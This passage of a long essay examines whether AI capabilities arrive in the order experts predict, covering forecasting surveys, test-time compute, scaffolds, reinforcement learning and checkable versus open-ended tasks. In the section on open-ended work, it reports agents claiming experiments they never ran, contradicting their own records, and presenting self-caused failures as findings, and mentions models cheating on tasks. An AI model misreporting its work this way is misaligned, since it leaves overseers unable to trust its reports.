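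Levermore also tested the order using the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (0 is perfect, and always answering 50% scores 0.25). The 2016 forecasts scored 0.21. Multiplying the forecast time to every milestone by 1.5 worsened the score to 0.27, and dividing it by 1.5 worsened the score to 0.29. Shuffling the dates among the milestones worsened it to 0.31, so removing the order hurt accuracy more than a large error in speed did. However, Levermore shuffled only once, and a different shuffle could have scored better or worse.

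The 2022 panel did much worse. Alexander finds a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between its predicted order and the actual order. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed and met five milestones that the panel had expected to take four to ten years. Alexander suspects that respondents were judging how hard each task sounded, and gave about three years for easy-sounding tasks, five to ten for medium ones and fifty for hard ones, whatever the year of the survey. In the six years between the two surveys, the typical forecast date moved three years later.

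### Mathematics before laundry

In 2016 researchers expected AI to fold laundry about 38 years before it could do mathematical research. No robot had met the laundry standard by 2023, and AI met the mathematics standard in 2026. If a robot has met the laundry standard since 2023, laundry came first by no more than about three years, and if none has, the order has reversed. The surveys asked what was feasible, not what businesses had adopted, so the fact that shops still employ people to fold clothes and most trucks still have drivers is only weak evidence that those milestones haven't been met.

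Later respondents made the same kind of mistake. In 2023 they expected a robot to be able to wire a house ten years before AI could solve a famous open problem. AI solved one within three years, but no robot is known to wire houses from a one-sentence request.

Experts also judged their own profession poorly. In 2016, their median forecast for automating truck driving was 10 to 13 years, depending on where respondents had studied, while their median for AI research was 80 to 124 years. In the 2023 survey, respondents asked to name an occupation likely to be among the last automated chose computing and mathematical jobs more often than any other category.

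Forecasters had begun to correct the order before the recent breakthroughs, however. By Alexander's figures, between 2016 and 2022 the expected date for publishable theorems moved from 2066 to 2037 and the date for the Putnam contest from 2051 to 2027. The date for laundry moved later, from about 2021 to 2027, so the gap between laundry and theorems shrank from about 45 years to ten. (These dates differ a little from the table's because they come only from respondents who gave a year for a fixed probability. The table also includes those who gave a probability for a fixed year.) Grace and colleagues found a similar correction for occupations. Forecast dates for truck drivers, surgeons and shop assistants were later in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016, while the date for AI researchers was earlier.

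Driving may fall further behind, since METR found that self-driving was improving much more slowly than software and mathematics.

Physical work lagged, which looks like Moravec's paradox, but Levermore found that AI also progressed more slowly than experts expected at games, and faster at text and coding. In 2016 the experts expected AI to take about three years to beat the best human players at new levels of Angry Birds, a video game about knocking down towers with a catapult. It had not done so by 2023. However, few laboratories have much reason to try. The survey told respondents to ignore whether anyone would, though a grader can see only what somebody has built, so neglected tasks will look harder than they are.

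### Forecasters who checked their own record

Ajeya Cotra's early-2026 revision, in Planned Obsolescence, is mainly about speed. In January Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than roughly 40 hours. By March Claude Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of the 19 longest tasks in METR's suite at least some of the time, and Cotra raised the forecast to over 100 hours. METR's November estimate of about a work week is close to the top of Cotra's original range, so the January forecast was too low but not absurd, and the revision may have been too high. The comparison is rough because the November estimate comes from a new set of longer tasks.

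The revision also contains evidence of an error about order, though Cotra doesn't describe it that way. Agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months, when the best measured horizon was about 12 hours. Those projects had unusually precise specifications. Agents could therefore do some month-long tasks before many day-long ones, and a forecaster who ranked tasks by length alone would have put them in the wrong order. Cotra suggests that many long projects are made up of many shorter tasks. The revision changed little about the skills expected to come last, as Cotra still thought AI was worse than people at research judgment and creativity.

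Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* makes it possible to score order and speed separately. The 421 forecasters were mostly early-career people who expected rapid progress. They predicted the best scores at the end of 2025 on five benchmarks, four of which use percentages:

| Benchmark | Score when forecasters began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
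| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasters got five of the six pairs in the right order. The exception was that Cybench, whose score they underestimated by 20 points, overtook SWE-bench Verified by about one point. But their predicted order was the same as the order of the starting scores, so anyone who assumed the order wouldn't change would have done equally well.

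The same forecasters did worse on dangerous capabilities. They gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three ratings rose in the same year, including the last, which forecasters had thought least likely to rise because many doubted that models could give real help to people with little training.

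Expert panels have continued to underestimate the speed of AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected AI to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from one calendar quarter. Experts disagreed more about mathematics. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the experts in a 2025 survey put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%. When experts disagree this much, a panel's median doesn't show the several different orders they predicted.

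### How much depends on the wording

Vague milestones can make forecasters seem to have got the order wrong when they did not. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, asked when milestones would be "achieved and made public", a stricter test than feasibility. The form of the question also affects the forecasts. Levermore notes that respondents asked for a date gave ten years as the point at which an AI hit song had a 50% chance, while those asked for a probability put the chance within ten years at 27.5%. The effect varied across the ten milestones that Levermore sampled and sometimes ran the other way, so it could reorder tasks with similar dates. Python code and Lego were about two months apart in the 2016 forecasts, so their relative order is uninformative. Wording is unlikely to explain the 38-year gap between the forecasts for laundry and mathematics.

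Whether AI has reached the mathematics milestone is open to dispute. Alpöge steered the search for the Riemann proof from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might combine, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The 2023 survey asked for a solution "without more input from humans", and this proof had such input. The 2016 version also required AI to choose its own theorems, but people had posed all three of the famous problems that AI settled this autumn. A strict grader could therefore judge the milestone unmet. But the question was whether a leading laboratory could meet it within a year, and after three such results in about three months, that seems likely.

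The difference between a demonstration and reliable use matters more. A system has to solve a famous open problem only once, and it can fail a thousand times along the way because a proof checker will identify the attempt that worked. A laundry robot has to succeed on one garment after another at a shop worker's pace. The order in which two tasks are achieved can depend on the success rate required, and the survey set a low rate for mathematics and a high one for laundry. If the laundry milestone had been to fold a single shirt once, it might well have come first. Part of the inversion therefore reflects how the milestones were defined, though the experts read the same definitions and still predicted that laundry would come decades earlier.

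The surveys count against the human match, the idea that what people find hard is also hard for AI, but they don't show whether the order is shared or lasting. In 2016 AI could neither fold laundry to the survey's standard nor prove publishable theorems, so no one has observed laundry being easier for AI at first and mathematics becoming easier later. Perhaps mathematics was always going to come first, and the experts were wrong about the order.

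Forecasters, however, need to know the order in advance. The 2025 forecasters could infer it from existing models' scores, and it barely changed over a single year. The researchers surveyed in 2016 had no such scores for most of their milestones, because no machine could yet make any progress on them. They had to rely on their own sense of difficulty, which was a poor substitute.

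## Can prompting, scaffolding and extra computation change the order?

Any order of difficulty inferred from models' scores depends on the prompts, tools and time limits those models had, all of which developers and users can change after training. Equal gains across tasks generally preserve the order, so each method's effect on it depends on which tasks the method helps most.

### A common unit for the gains

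In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) expressed such gains in a single unit. A method's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which developers would have to increase training computation to get the same improvement without the method. If giving a model a calculator improves its performance as much as training it with five times the computation would, the gain is 5.

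This unit suits questions about order because it measures how much sooner a task arrives as developers scale models up. Suppose that with pretraining alone, task B needs ten times as much computation as task A. If a method has a gain of 20 on B and 1 on A, B arrives first, at half the computation that A needs. If the gain on A is 5 instead, A still arrives first, because B's gain is only four times A's, which is too small to close the tenfold gap.

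Davidson and colleagues based their figures on other researchers' published results rather than experiments of their own. Those results mostly gave them lower bounds, and researchers tend to publish the benchmarks on which their method does best. The figures are rough, but they vary so much between tasks that few of these methods can count as general.

| Method | A task with a large gain | A task with a small gain |
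|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt | A suite of language-understanding tests: over 26 | Physical common sense: about 2 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Joining letters taken from several words: over 67 | School mathematics: about 9, and less on some other tests |
| Calculator, search engine and other tools | Arithmetic, facts and dates: over 20 | Translation: none |
| Retrieval of stored text | Predicting Wikipedia text: 43 | Predicting the last word of a passage: almost none |

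Worked examples show a model what kind of answer the task calls for, so they should help most when the model has the knowledge but misreads the question. This may be why one solved example helped PaLM on the inverse-scaling tasks.

Step-by-step reasoning helps for a different reason. A model does a limited amount of calculation for each word it produces, and some problems need more steps in sequence than that allows. If the model writes out its intermediate results, it can use them in later steps. Joining letters is trivial but takes several steps, which is probably why step-by-step reasoning improved performance on it so much. A question that only requires recalling a fact has few steps to write down.

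Tools let a program do reliably what the model does unreliably. A calculator removes arithmetic errors, which cause many failures on word problems but don't affect choosing the better of two essays. A code interpreter helps with more tasks because the model can run a program, see what went wrong and fix it. Access to a tool isn't always enough, though. The translation result in the table comes from Toolformer, a small model that researchers fine-tuned to use several tools, including a translation system.

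Retrieval finds stored passages that resemble the current text and supplies them to the model. It helps when a document contains the missing information, but much less when the current text already includes everything the task requires.

Agent scaffolds combine several of these methods. LATS, a scaffold that Davidson and colleagues reviewed, had a model try different actions, run its code, estimate which attempts were promising and reflect on its failures. With LATS, GPT-3.5 beat a simply prompted GPT-4 at writing short programs, a gain of more than 10, though it used about 80 times as much computation per problem. Scaffolds like this should help most on tasks with many steps and clear signs of failure.

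### Many attempts and a way to choose

A model can also attempt a task many times and submit the best result. If it succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model makes several independent attempts at a task, the chance that at least one succeeds increases with p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. So if every task gets the same number of attempts and someone can always pick out a correct one, the tasks keep their order of difficulty.

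Extra attempts can change the order if only some of the tasks have a reliable check. A model that proves a certain theorem one time in ten has a 65% chance of proving it at least once in ten attempts, and will almost always do so in a hundred. A proof checker will find the valid proof. If the same model writes an excellent essay three times in ten, the essay is easier than the theorem on a single attempt. But if nobody can tell which drafts are excellent, the chance of choosing an excellent one stays at 30% however many the model writes, so the theorem is easier with ten attempts.

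AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, discarded candidate programs that failed the example tests in the problem. Davidson and colleagues estimate that giving it a thousand times as many candidates improved its performance more than a hundredfold increase in training computation would have. School mathematics problems had no such tests, so researchers trained a second model to judge 100 candidate solutions, which Davidson and colleagues estimate was worth more than a 26-fold increase in training computation.

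Extra attempts can reverse the order of a model's average scores on two benchmarks, even if every answer can be checked. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each question on one benchmark, while on another it always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest. With one attempt per question, it scores 30% on the first and 50% on the second, but with ten attempts it scores 97% and 50%.

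### The same models with different budgets

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has measured something close to this. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models, from Claude Opus 4 to GPT-5.4, on five benchmarks using one simple scaffold. Each run could use 5 to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark, and the model could keep submitting new answers. In half the runs, the model was told after each submission whether it was right.

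The table gives averages across the models. The second column is the gain, in points, from raising the token budget above the level that published evaluations normally use. The other columns give the percentage of tasks solved on the first answer, by any answer in one long run, and by any answer when ten shorter runs share the same total budget. The first-answer figures are approximate and come from subtracting the gain reported for repeated answers.

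| Benchmark | Gain from a larger budget | First answer | One long run | Ten shorter runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 11.7 | 56% | 63% | 65% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 1.3 | 55% | 66% | 72% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 0.3 | 53% | 67% | 70% |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 0.3 | 36% | 50% | 78% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 11.9 | 24% | 42% | 61% |

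The top three benchmarks are too close together to rank, especially since FrontierMath had only 12 problems. But HealthBench clearly changes places with TerminalBench, going from about 19 points behind on first answers to 6 points ahead with ten runs. A likely explanation is that models have a moderate chance of success on most medical questions, but tend to either consistently solve or consistently fail a given software task.

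This swap depends on how the researchers graded the answers. HealthBench gives partial credit, and they counted an answer as correct if it scored above the median, so a stricter pass mark might have prevented the swap. They also gave a model credit if any of its answers was right. On HealthBench, models often replaced a good answer with a worse one, so counting only the last answer lowered scores there more than on any other benchmark, while scores on SWE-Bench Pro didn't change. HealthBench may therefore be the easier of the two for these models only when the user can recognise a good medical answer.

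Telling the models whether they were right also helped more on Humanity's Last Exam than on SWE-Bench Pro. On Humanity's Last Exam, answering repeatedly added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, it added 16 points with feedback and 13 without.

Gains from larger budgets are hard to compare because the usual budgets differ widely. Evaluators normally allow about 64,000 tokens for a question in Humanity's Last Exam and up to 16 million for a task in SWE-Bench Pro. The software benchmarks gained little partly because their budgets were already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved software scores by about 25%. On HealthBench, however, every model stopped improving within the usual budget of only 16,000 tokens. A forecaster who ranks benchmarks by their published scores may therefore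 be comparing a quick attempt at one with a long attempt at another.

In the 2026 conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown proposes replacing single scores with curves that plot performance against computation. These curves would also show at what level of computation two benchmarks switch order of difficulty.

### Budgets and long tasks

A small token budget makes long tasks look harder than they are. Across 211 software tasks and 78 security tasks, AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task rose almost in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, even if each step is easy. One simulated cyberattack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model could complete it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

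For security tasks, AISI estimated that the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Part of the larger budget covers the extra work that longer tasks require, just as a person would need more time for them. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this from cases where the model's cost rises relative to the cost of a person doing the same task. Raising a tight token limit can move long, simple tasks ahead of short, hard ones in the order, but this mostly corrects a distortion that the limit had caused.

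Spending more probably can't fully replace a better model. In a note on measuring ability, METR (2026) says there is some reason to believe that new models reach scores earlier ones could hardly have reached, however much was spent. It also suggests that on most current tasks, the benefit of extra spending levels off sooner for AI agents than for people.

### Two kinds of test-time scaling

Test-time scaling means improving a model's performance by using more computation while it works on a task. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (2026), James Tillman of the research organisation Forethought distinguishes two kinds by whether performance keeps improving beyond the amount of computation the model used per task in training. If a model never reasoned for more than 100,000 tokens in training, the first kind of scaling helps only up to about that length, and a million tokens are no better than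 100,000. In the second kind, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation, performance keeps rising well past that length.

His clearest example comes from *The Markovian Thinker*, a 2025 paper by Aghajohari and colleagues, who trained two versions of a small model on competition mathematics. The first reasoned without interruption for up to 24,000 tokens. For the second, the software regularly deleted all but the last 4,000 tokens, and the model continued from those. The first version levelled off at about 30% once it reached the training limit. The second was still improving at 128,000 tokens, where it scored about 35%.

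Tillman thinks leading companies achieved something similar around the end of 2025 through compaction, in which a model summarises its work and continues from the summary. The evidence is circumstantial, because the companies don't publish how much computation they use per task in training. In one analysis he cites, to match the gain a person gets from thinking ten times as long, Claude Opus 4.5 needed 370 times as many tokens and Opus 4.6 only 46 times as many, though the margins of error are large. However, METR found that compaction didn't lengthen the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI had trained to use it.

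Extrapolation would leave the order mostly intact if it worked equally well everywhere, but Tillman expects it to work best where a model can recognise partial progress, as in mathematics and hacking, and to spread to other fields later. A model could then fail to solve a hard mathematical problem with a budget of ten dollars but solve it with ten thousand, while the extra money would hardly help with a question of research judgment. The order of those two tasks would depend on the budget, so a forecast of which comes first should include the budget it assumes.

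### Using fine-tuning and hints to look ahead

Fine-tuning does change the model, but researchers can use a small amount of it to see which abilities are close. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, took checkpoints of a small model that did little better than chance on four benchmarks. They fine-tuned the checkpoints on each benchmark separately, using different numbers of examples. The fine-tuned models rose above chance at an earlier stage of pretraining, and more examples moved this emergence point earlier still. The researchers fitted the shift with

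E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples, E is the pretraining error at which scores start to rise, and k, α and C are constants estimated for each benchmark. Reducing D to the handful of examples that fit in an ordinary prompt gives a prediction of when models will manage the task without fine-tuning.

The predictions were accurate on all four benchmarks, but they could not be made far in advance. The researchers could predict emergence on MMLU and school mathematics from models trained with about a quarter of the necessary computation, and on tests of common sense and grammar from models trained with about half. These figures measure how early the researchers could predict an ability, not how much earlier fine-tuning made it appear, so they don't show that the order of the benchmarks changed. But the researchers fine-tuned for one benchmark at a time, so anyone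 could use the same method to make models succeed at a single task earlier.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, could look much further ahead. They left the models unchanged and made the questions easier, for example by including part of a worked solution in the prompt. Even models that scored near zero without help improved smoothly as the hints grew, much as they would have if they had been larger. From models trained with at most 10^20 operations, the researchers predicted the score on school mathematics of a model trained with a thousand times as many. They were within 3 percentage points, while the standard method was off by 13.

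Hints mostly preserved the order of the models, but van Adrichem and colleagues didn't test whether tasks keep their order. Forecasters may not need that result, because with either method they can use evidence about each task to estimate when models will be able to do it, without assuming that models must master an easier one first. But both methods require training examples or solutions, which may not exist for the capabilities that matter most.

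### Revealed ability or a new system?

Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning brings out an ability the model already has or speeds up a real change inside it. People disagree similarly about prompts and scaffolds. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* (2024) quotes the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner's definition of "unhobbling", which includes both "unlocking latent capabilities" and giving models tools. These two kinds of improvement may have quite different effects on the order in which capabilities arrive.

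If prompting, scaffolding and extra computation only reveal abilities a model already has, then each model has one underlying order of difficulty, which poor prompts or too little computation obscure. The best evidence for this view is how well repeated attempts work. Choosing the best of ten answers doesn't change the model, so the model must already have been able to produce that answer. On this view, forecasters should rank tasks by how models score with the best available help.

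The opposing view is that a model and its scaffold form a new system with its own order of difficulty. Davidson and colleagues describe an agent built on GPT-4 that searched the web, planned chemical syntheses and sent instructions to a robot that handles liquids. They give no compute-equivalent gain for agents like this, because no amount of extra training would let a language model without tools do these tasks.

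The second view seems more useful for forecasting. Better prompts and more attempts may approach a limit set by the model, but tools have no such limit. If someone connects a model to a chess engine, winning at chess becomes one of its easiest tasks, though the model itself plays no better. A forecaster who wants to know what AI systems will do therefore has to predict which tools people will build, and can't infer that from the model's own order of difficulty.

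We can sometimes tell which view fits a particular method from how often the model succeeds without it. If the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a method that raises its success rate may only be selecting or encouraging something it could already do. If it never succeeds in a very large number of attempts, the method has probably added something. Long runs are hard to classify. Models solved about 8% of AISI's security tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, but a model also needs the ability to use such a budget. According to Tillman, earlier Claude models tended to imagine time limits during very long programming tasks, while Opus 4.6 kept working.

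### Gains that fade or reverse

A better model can make a scaffold unnecessary. In 2024, *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* asked whether scaffolds and tools could make up for language models' trouble with planning and unfamiliar puzzles. GPT-4o had done very well on the ARC puzzles with a Python interpreter, but general-purpose agents such as AutoGPT had been disappointing. The post gave a 10% chance that language models alone would reach the ARC prize's target before hybrid systems did. Four months later, an update reported much better results on block-stacking puzzles, which came from a new model, the early reasoning model o1-preview, rather than a better scaffold.

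Developers had by then trained models to reason step by step without being prompted to. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* puts the compute-equivalent gain of reasoning models at about 10 on three tests of science and mathematics. The questions on all three tests have definite answers, so the figure may not apply to other kinds of work.

Newer models also gain less from being run several times. McFadyen and colleagues found this on all five benchmarks, though the trends are rough because there were only six models. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did worse when the budget was split across ten short runs than when it all went to one long run. If a scaffold moves one task ahead of another by making several attempts, a later model may undo the change in order by solving both on the first attempt.

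Larger token budgets are an exception, because newer models use them better. On AISI's security tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened one recent model's time horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and older models gained less. As models improve, extra tokens should therefore help more on long tasks.

More reasoning can also lower scores. McFadyen and colleagues cite several studies that found this, including *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema and colleagues, 2025). Their own models sometimes abandoned good medical answers. If longer reasoning lowers scores on one task and raises them on another, it can reverse the order of the two tasks without any change to the model or its tools.

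## Does reinforcement learning change the order?

Unlike prompts, tools and larger budgets, reinforcement learning changes the trained model itself, and developers can apply it to some tasks and not to others. It probably moves program-checkable tasks ahead of tasks that only people can judge. Among the checkable tasks, it seems more likely to follow the existing order.

### How the training works

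Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards requires a large set of tasks and an automatic check for each, such as an answer key, a suite of software tests or a proof checker. In a common version, each round of training has four steps:

1. The model attempts the same task several times, say 16. It chooses its words partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. The check gives each attempt a 1 if it passes and a 0 if it fails.
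3. The training software subtracts the average score of the 16 attempts from each score, so a success counts for more when successes are rare.
4. The software adjusts the model so that the words in above-average attempts become more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

Nobody has to show the model a solution, but the model does have to find one. If all 16 attempts fail, or all succeed, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. With a success rate of p and n attempts, the chance of getting at least one success and one failure is

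1 − p^n − (1 − p)^n

With 16 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 56% on a task that the model solves one time in twenty, 1.6% on a task that it solves one time in a thousand, and zero on a task that it never solves. A model training on a fixed pool of tasks should therefore master them roughly in order of how difficult they were for it before training.

Reinforcement learning is more likely to change the order between tasks that can be checked quickly and tasks that can't. Training on 10,000 tasks, with 16 attempts at each and ten passes through the whole set, takes 1.6 million checks. If each check is a one-second software test, a thousand computers can finish them in under half an hour. If each check is an expert reading an essay for 15 minutes, they take about 200 years of full-time work. Essays can then improve only through quicker, less accurate judgments or through gains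 that spread from other tasks. Such uneven gains would help explain Krakauer's finding that the general factor weakened after reasoning models arrived, if that finding holds up.

### A twentyfold gap in software

In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt estimated how much better AI does on software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy to check. These tasks also take few resources to check and need no ideas beyond those already on the internet. Greenblatt had expected AI's time horizon on them to be about 4 times as long as on METR's ordinary suite, but now estimated around 20 times and considered a gap of well over 100 times plausible. At the pace of 2025, a twentyfold gap equals about 15 months of progress.

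Greenblatt thought that public models, given good scaffolds and about as much money as hiring a person would cost, had a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years on such tasks. He thought the horizon was much shorter at 90% reliability.

Much of the evidence came from Greenblatt's own experiments. Two were software projects that would take a person between 3 and 30 years. With an hour or two of initial written guidance and some later reminders, the agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. In one project, they came close to matching a large commercial program in some respects, though their version had bugs and lacked features. In the other, the result was mostly worse than the best open-source program of its type. Like Cotra, Greenblatt also cites a C compiler that AI agents wrote and some cybersecurity results.

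The same set-up did much worse on an AI research task that was just as easy to check. People had already optimised what the agents were meant to improve, so further progress needed good ideas. The agents made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, and spent most of their time on small adjustments.

The twentyfold figure is best read as an informed guess. It rests on one person's judgments of a few tasks, and Redwood Research doesn't identify the two large projects. Doing a few months of useful work on a project that takes several years also isn't the same as finishing it.

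It's also unclear how much of the gap comes from reinforcement learning. Greenblatt points out that a check that is easy to run helps in two ways: companies can train on the task, and the agent can use the check while it works, repeatedly writing tests, running them and fixing what fails. A simple calculation shows how much the second benefit could do by itself. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps, and any mistake it doesn't fix ruins the project.

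| Length of project | Success with no repairs | Success if tests catch 95% of mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 90% | 99.5% |
| 69 steps | 50% | 97% |
| 500 steps | 0.7% | 78% |
| 1,386 steps | About zero | 50% |

Catching 95% of mistakes makes the 50% horizon twenty times as long, with no change to the model. Greenblatt suspects that most of the advantage comes from this. By the post's estimate, AI is far ahead on tasks it can check for itself compared with tasks that only its trainers can check, and only a little further ahead on those than on tasks that are hard for anyone to check. METR's suite supports this view, because a program can grade its tasks too, so developers could train on similar ones, yet AI has the shorter horizons on them.

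The two benefits are hard to separate in practice, though. An agent has to keep testing and repairing its work for days, and it probably learned to do this from reinforcement learning on software tasks.

### Rebuilding real programs

*MirrorCode*, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, tests this kind of work under stricter conditions. An agent has to rebuild one of 25 existing programs without seeing its source code or using the internet. It can read the documentation, run the original program on any input and run its own version against a set of sample tests. Epoch AI hides about a third of the tests so that an agent can't pass by storing the answers, and counts a program as solved only if the output is identical to the original's on every test.

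Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. The best versions failed one test out of 2,001, so the program remains unsolved under the strict rule. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. At 40 hours a week, Epoch's estimate is 7 to 57 times the 12-hour horizon that METR had estimated for a leading model in early March. One result can't establish a time horizon, but it is consistent with Greenblatt's estimate.

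Within this kind of work, larger programs were still harder for models when the benchmark appeared. Opus 4.7 led with 56% in June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode* reports that every model failed on the most complex tasks, even though one run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600.

Two things could make the results look better than they are. The programs are open source, so the originals were probably in the models' pretraining data. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that models solved some programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on others they did seem to have memorised. Memorisation may have helped, but it can't explain all the results. A reader of the newsletter also objected that most of these programs are collections of small standard functions, each easy to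 write. If so, these are long projects of the kind Cotra described, made up of many shorter tasks, and their length overstates their difficulty.

### Work that nobody can check automatically

Results are far weaker on open-ended tasks. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between these tasks and those that are easy to verify, and cites an experiment in which experts rejected research papers written by AI agents.

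Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese republication of a Nature Portfolio article, reports that Kapoor and other researchers gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two machine-learning papers, with six days and $3,000 in computing credit for each. The papers' original authors scored the agent's versions 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6. The agent ran hundreds of experiments, reviewed the literature competently and noticed when it had made something up. But it committed to a hypothesis too early, didn't go back when a method failed and reviewed its own work too leniently. Some outside experts thought a more restrictive scaffold would fix part of the problem.

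Two papers are a small sample, but larger tests had similar results. For *Into the Unknown*, Welleck (2026) worked with scientists at US national laboratories. Each scientist contributed an unpublished next step from their own research and a list of conditions that a good paper on it would have to meet. Nine frontier agents wrote 15 papers each. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, usually because the agent had claimed work it never did or reported numbers that contradicted its own records.

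Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks from Epoch AI's daily work. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. Models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that require judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, and then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 made a more cluttered graphic than a human designer did, even after it was shown many examples of Epoch's house style.

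So an AI agent can nearly reproduce a program that would take an engineer weeks, but can't reliably design a good graphic. Ranking those tasks by human working time would give the opposite order. There is less evidence that the gap is growing, because each of these studies covers only one point in time. Showing growth would require giving the same open-ended tasks to several generations of models. The pass marks also differ, and satisfying every condition on a scientist's list is a much harder standard than a 50% time horizon. Models also learn to do some of these tasks. Hong and colleagues, for example, dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try.

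Besides being harder to check, open-ended work tends to need new ideas. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to discover a training technique as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. The agents could measure their progress by running experiments, and spent thousands of dollars' worth of computing on them, but their best attempt achieved only 15% of the gain from the human technique. The famous mathematical problems that AI settled in the autumn of 2026 must have needed new ideas too. AI may have done better on those because a proof checker can reject a bad idea with almost no computing, whereas testing a training technique means training a model.

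### A search for the gap inside METR's suite

If easy checking and familiar methods make tasks easier for AI, the effect might also appear among METR's own tasks. A researcher looked for it there in June 2026 and found almost no effect.

The researcher placed GPT-5.4 inside each task's environment, with the tools an agent would have, and asked it to rate the task on about 25 features. Most were yes-or-no questions, such as whether an agent can easily check its score, whether it can improve in small steps without starting again, whether the task resembles those that companies train on, and whether it needs ideas that aren't already public. For two OpenAI models (GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.2) and two Anthropic ones (Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6), the researcher then calculated how much better or worse the model had done on each task than METR's fit predicted from the task's length. The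 models should have beaten the prediction on tasks where the score is easy to check.

Before running the full analysis, the researcher named the three features that seemed most promising, including a version of Greenblatt's category that wasn't limited to software. All three had small effects with wide margins of error, and one effect was in the opposite direction from what was expected. Only one feature in a longer list reached statistical significance: whether an agent could solve the task by combining approaches it already knew. It was barely significant, and on only one of three measures.

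The researcher concluded that simple, measurable properties may not describe what AI is good at, but still believed the gap was real. METR's suite contains only software tasks that a program can grade, so it leaves out most of the contrast. The ratings were rough, and the researcher had checked only some of them by hand. Models that cheat on a task score zero even if they could have solved it without cheating, and the estimates of human time are imperfect. The researcher guessed that AI does best on tasks close to its training and on those where it can improve a solution bit by bit, but the data neither supported this nor ruled it out.

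The suite's narrow range is a serious limitation, because when a feature varies little within a sample, its correlation with anything else shrinks. Suppose checkability and AI performance correlate at 0.6 across all kinds of work. In a set of tasks where checkability varies only a third as much, the correlation would fall to about 0.24, which is easy to miss when the ratings are noisy. The result is therefore weak evidence about the gap between software and scientific judgment.

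It does count against the simpler theory that letting an agent see its score is enough to make a software task much easier. If that alone had made time horizons twenty times as long, tasks near the limit of the models' abilities should have stood out. It counts less against Greenblatt's explanation, which concerns projects far longer than METR's, where an agent has time to make and repair hundreds of mistakes. In the table above, repairs add less than ten points on a 10-step task and nearly eighty on a 500-step one.

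### Does the training create ability or concentrate it?

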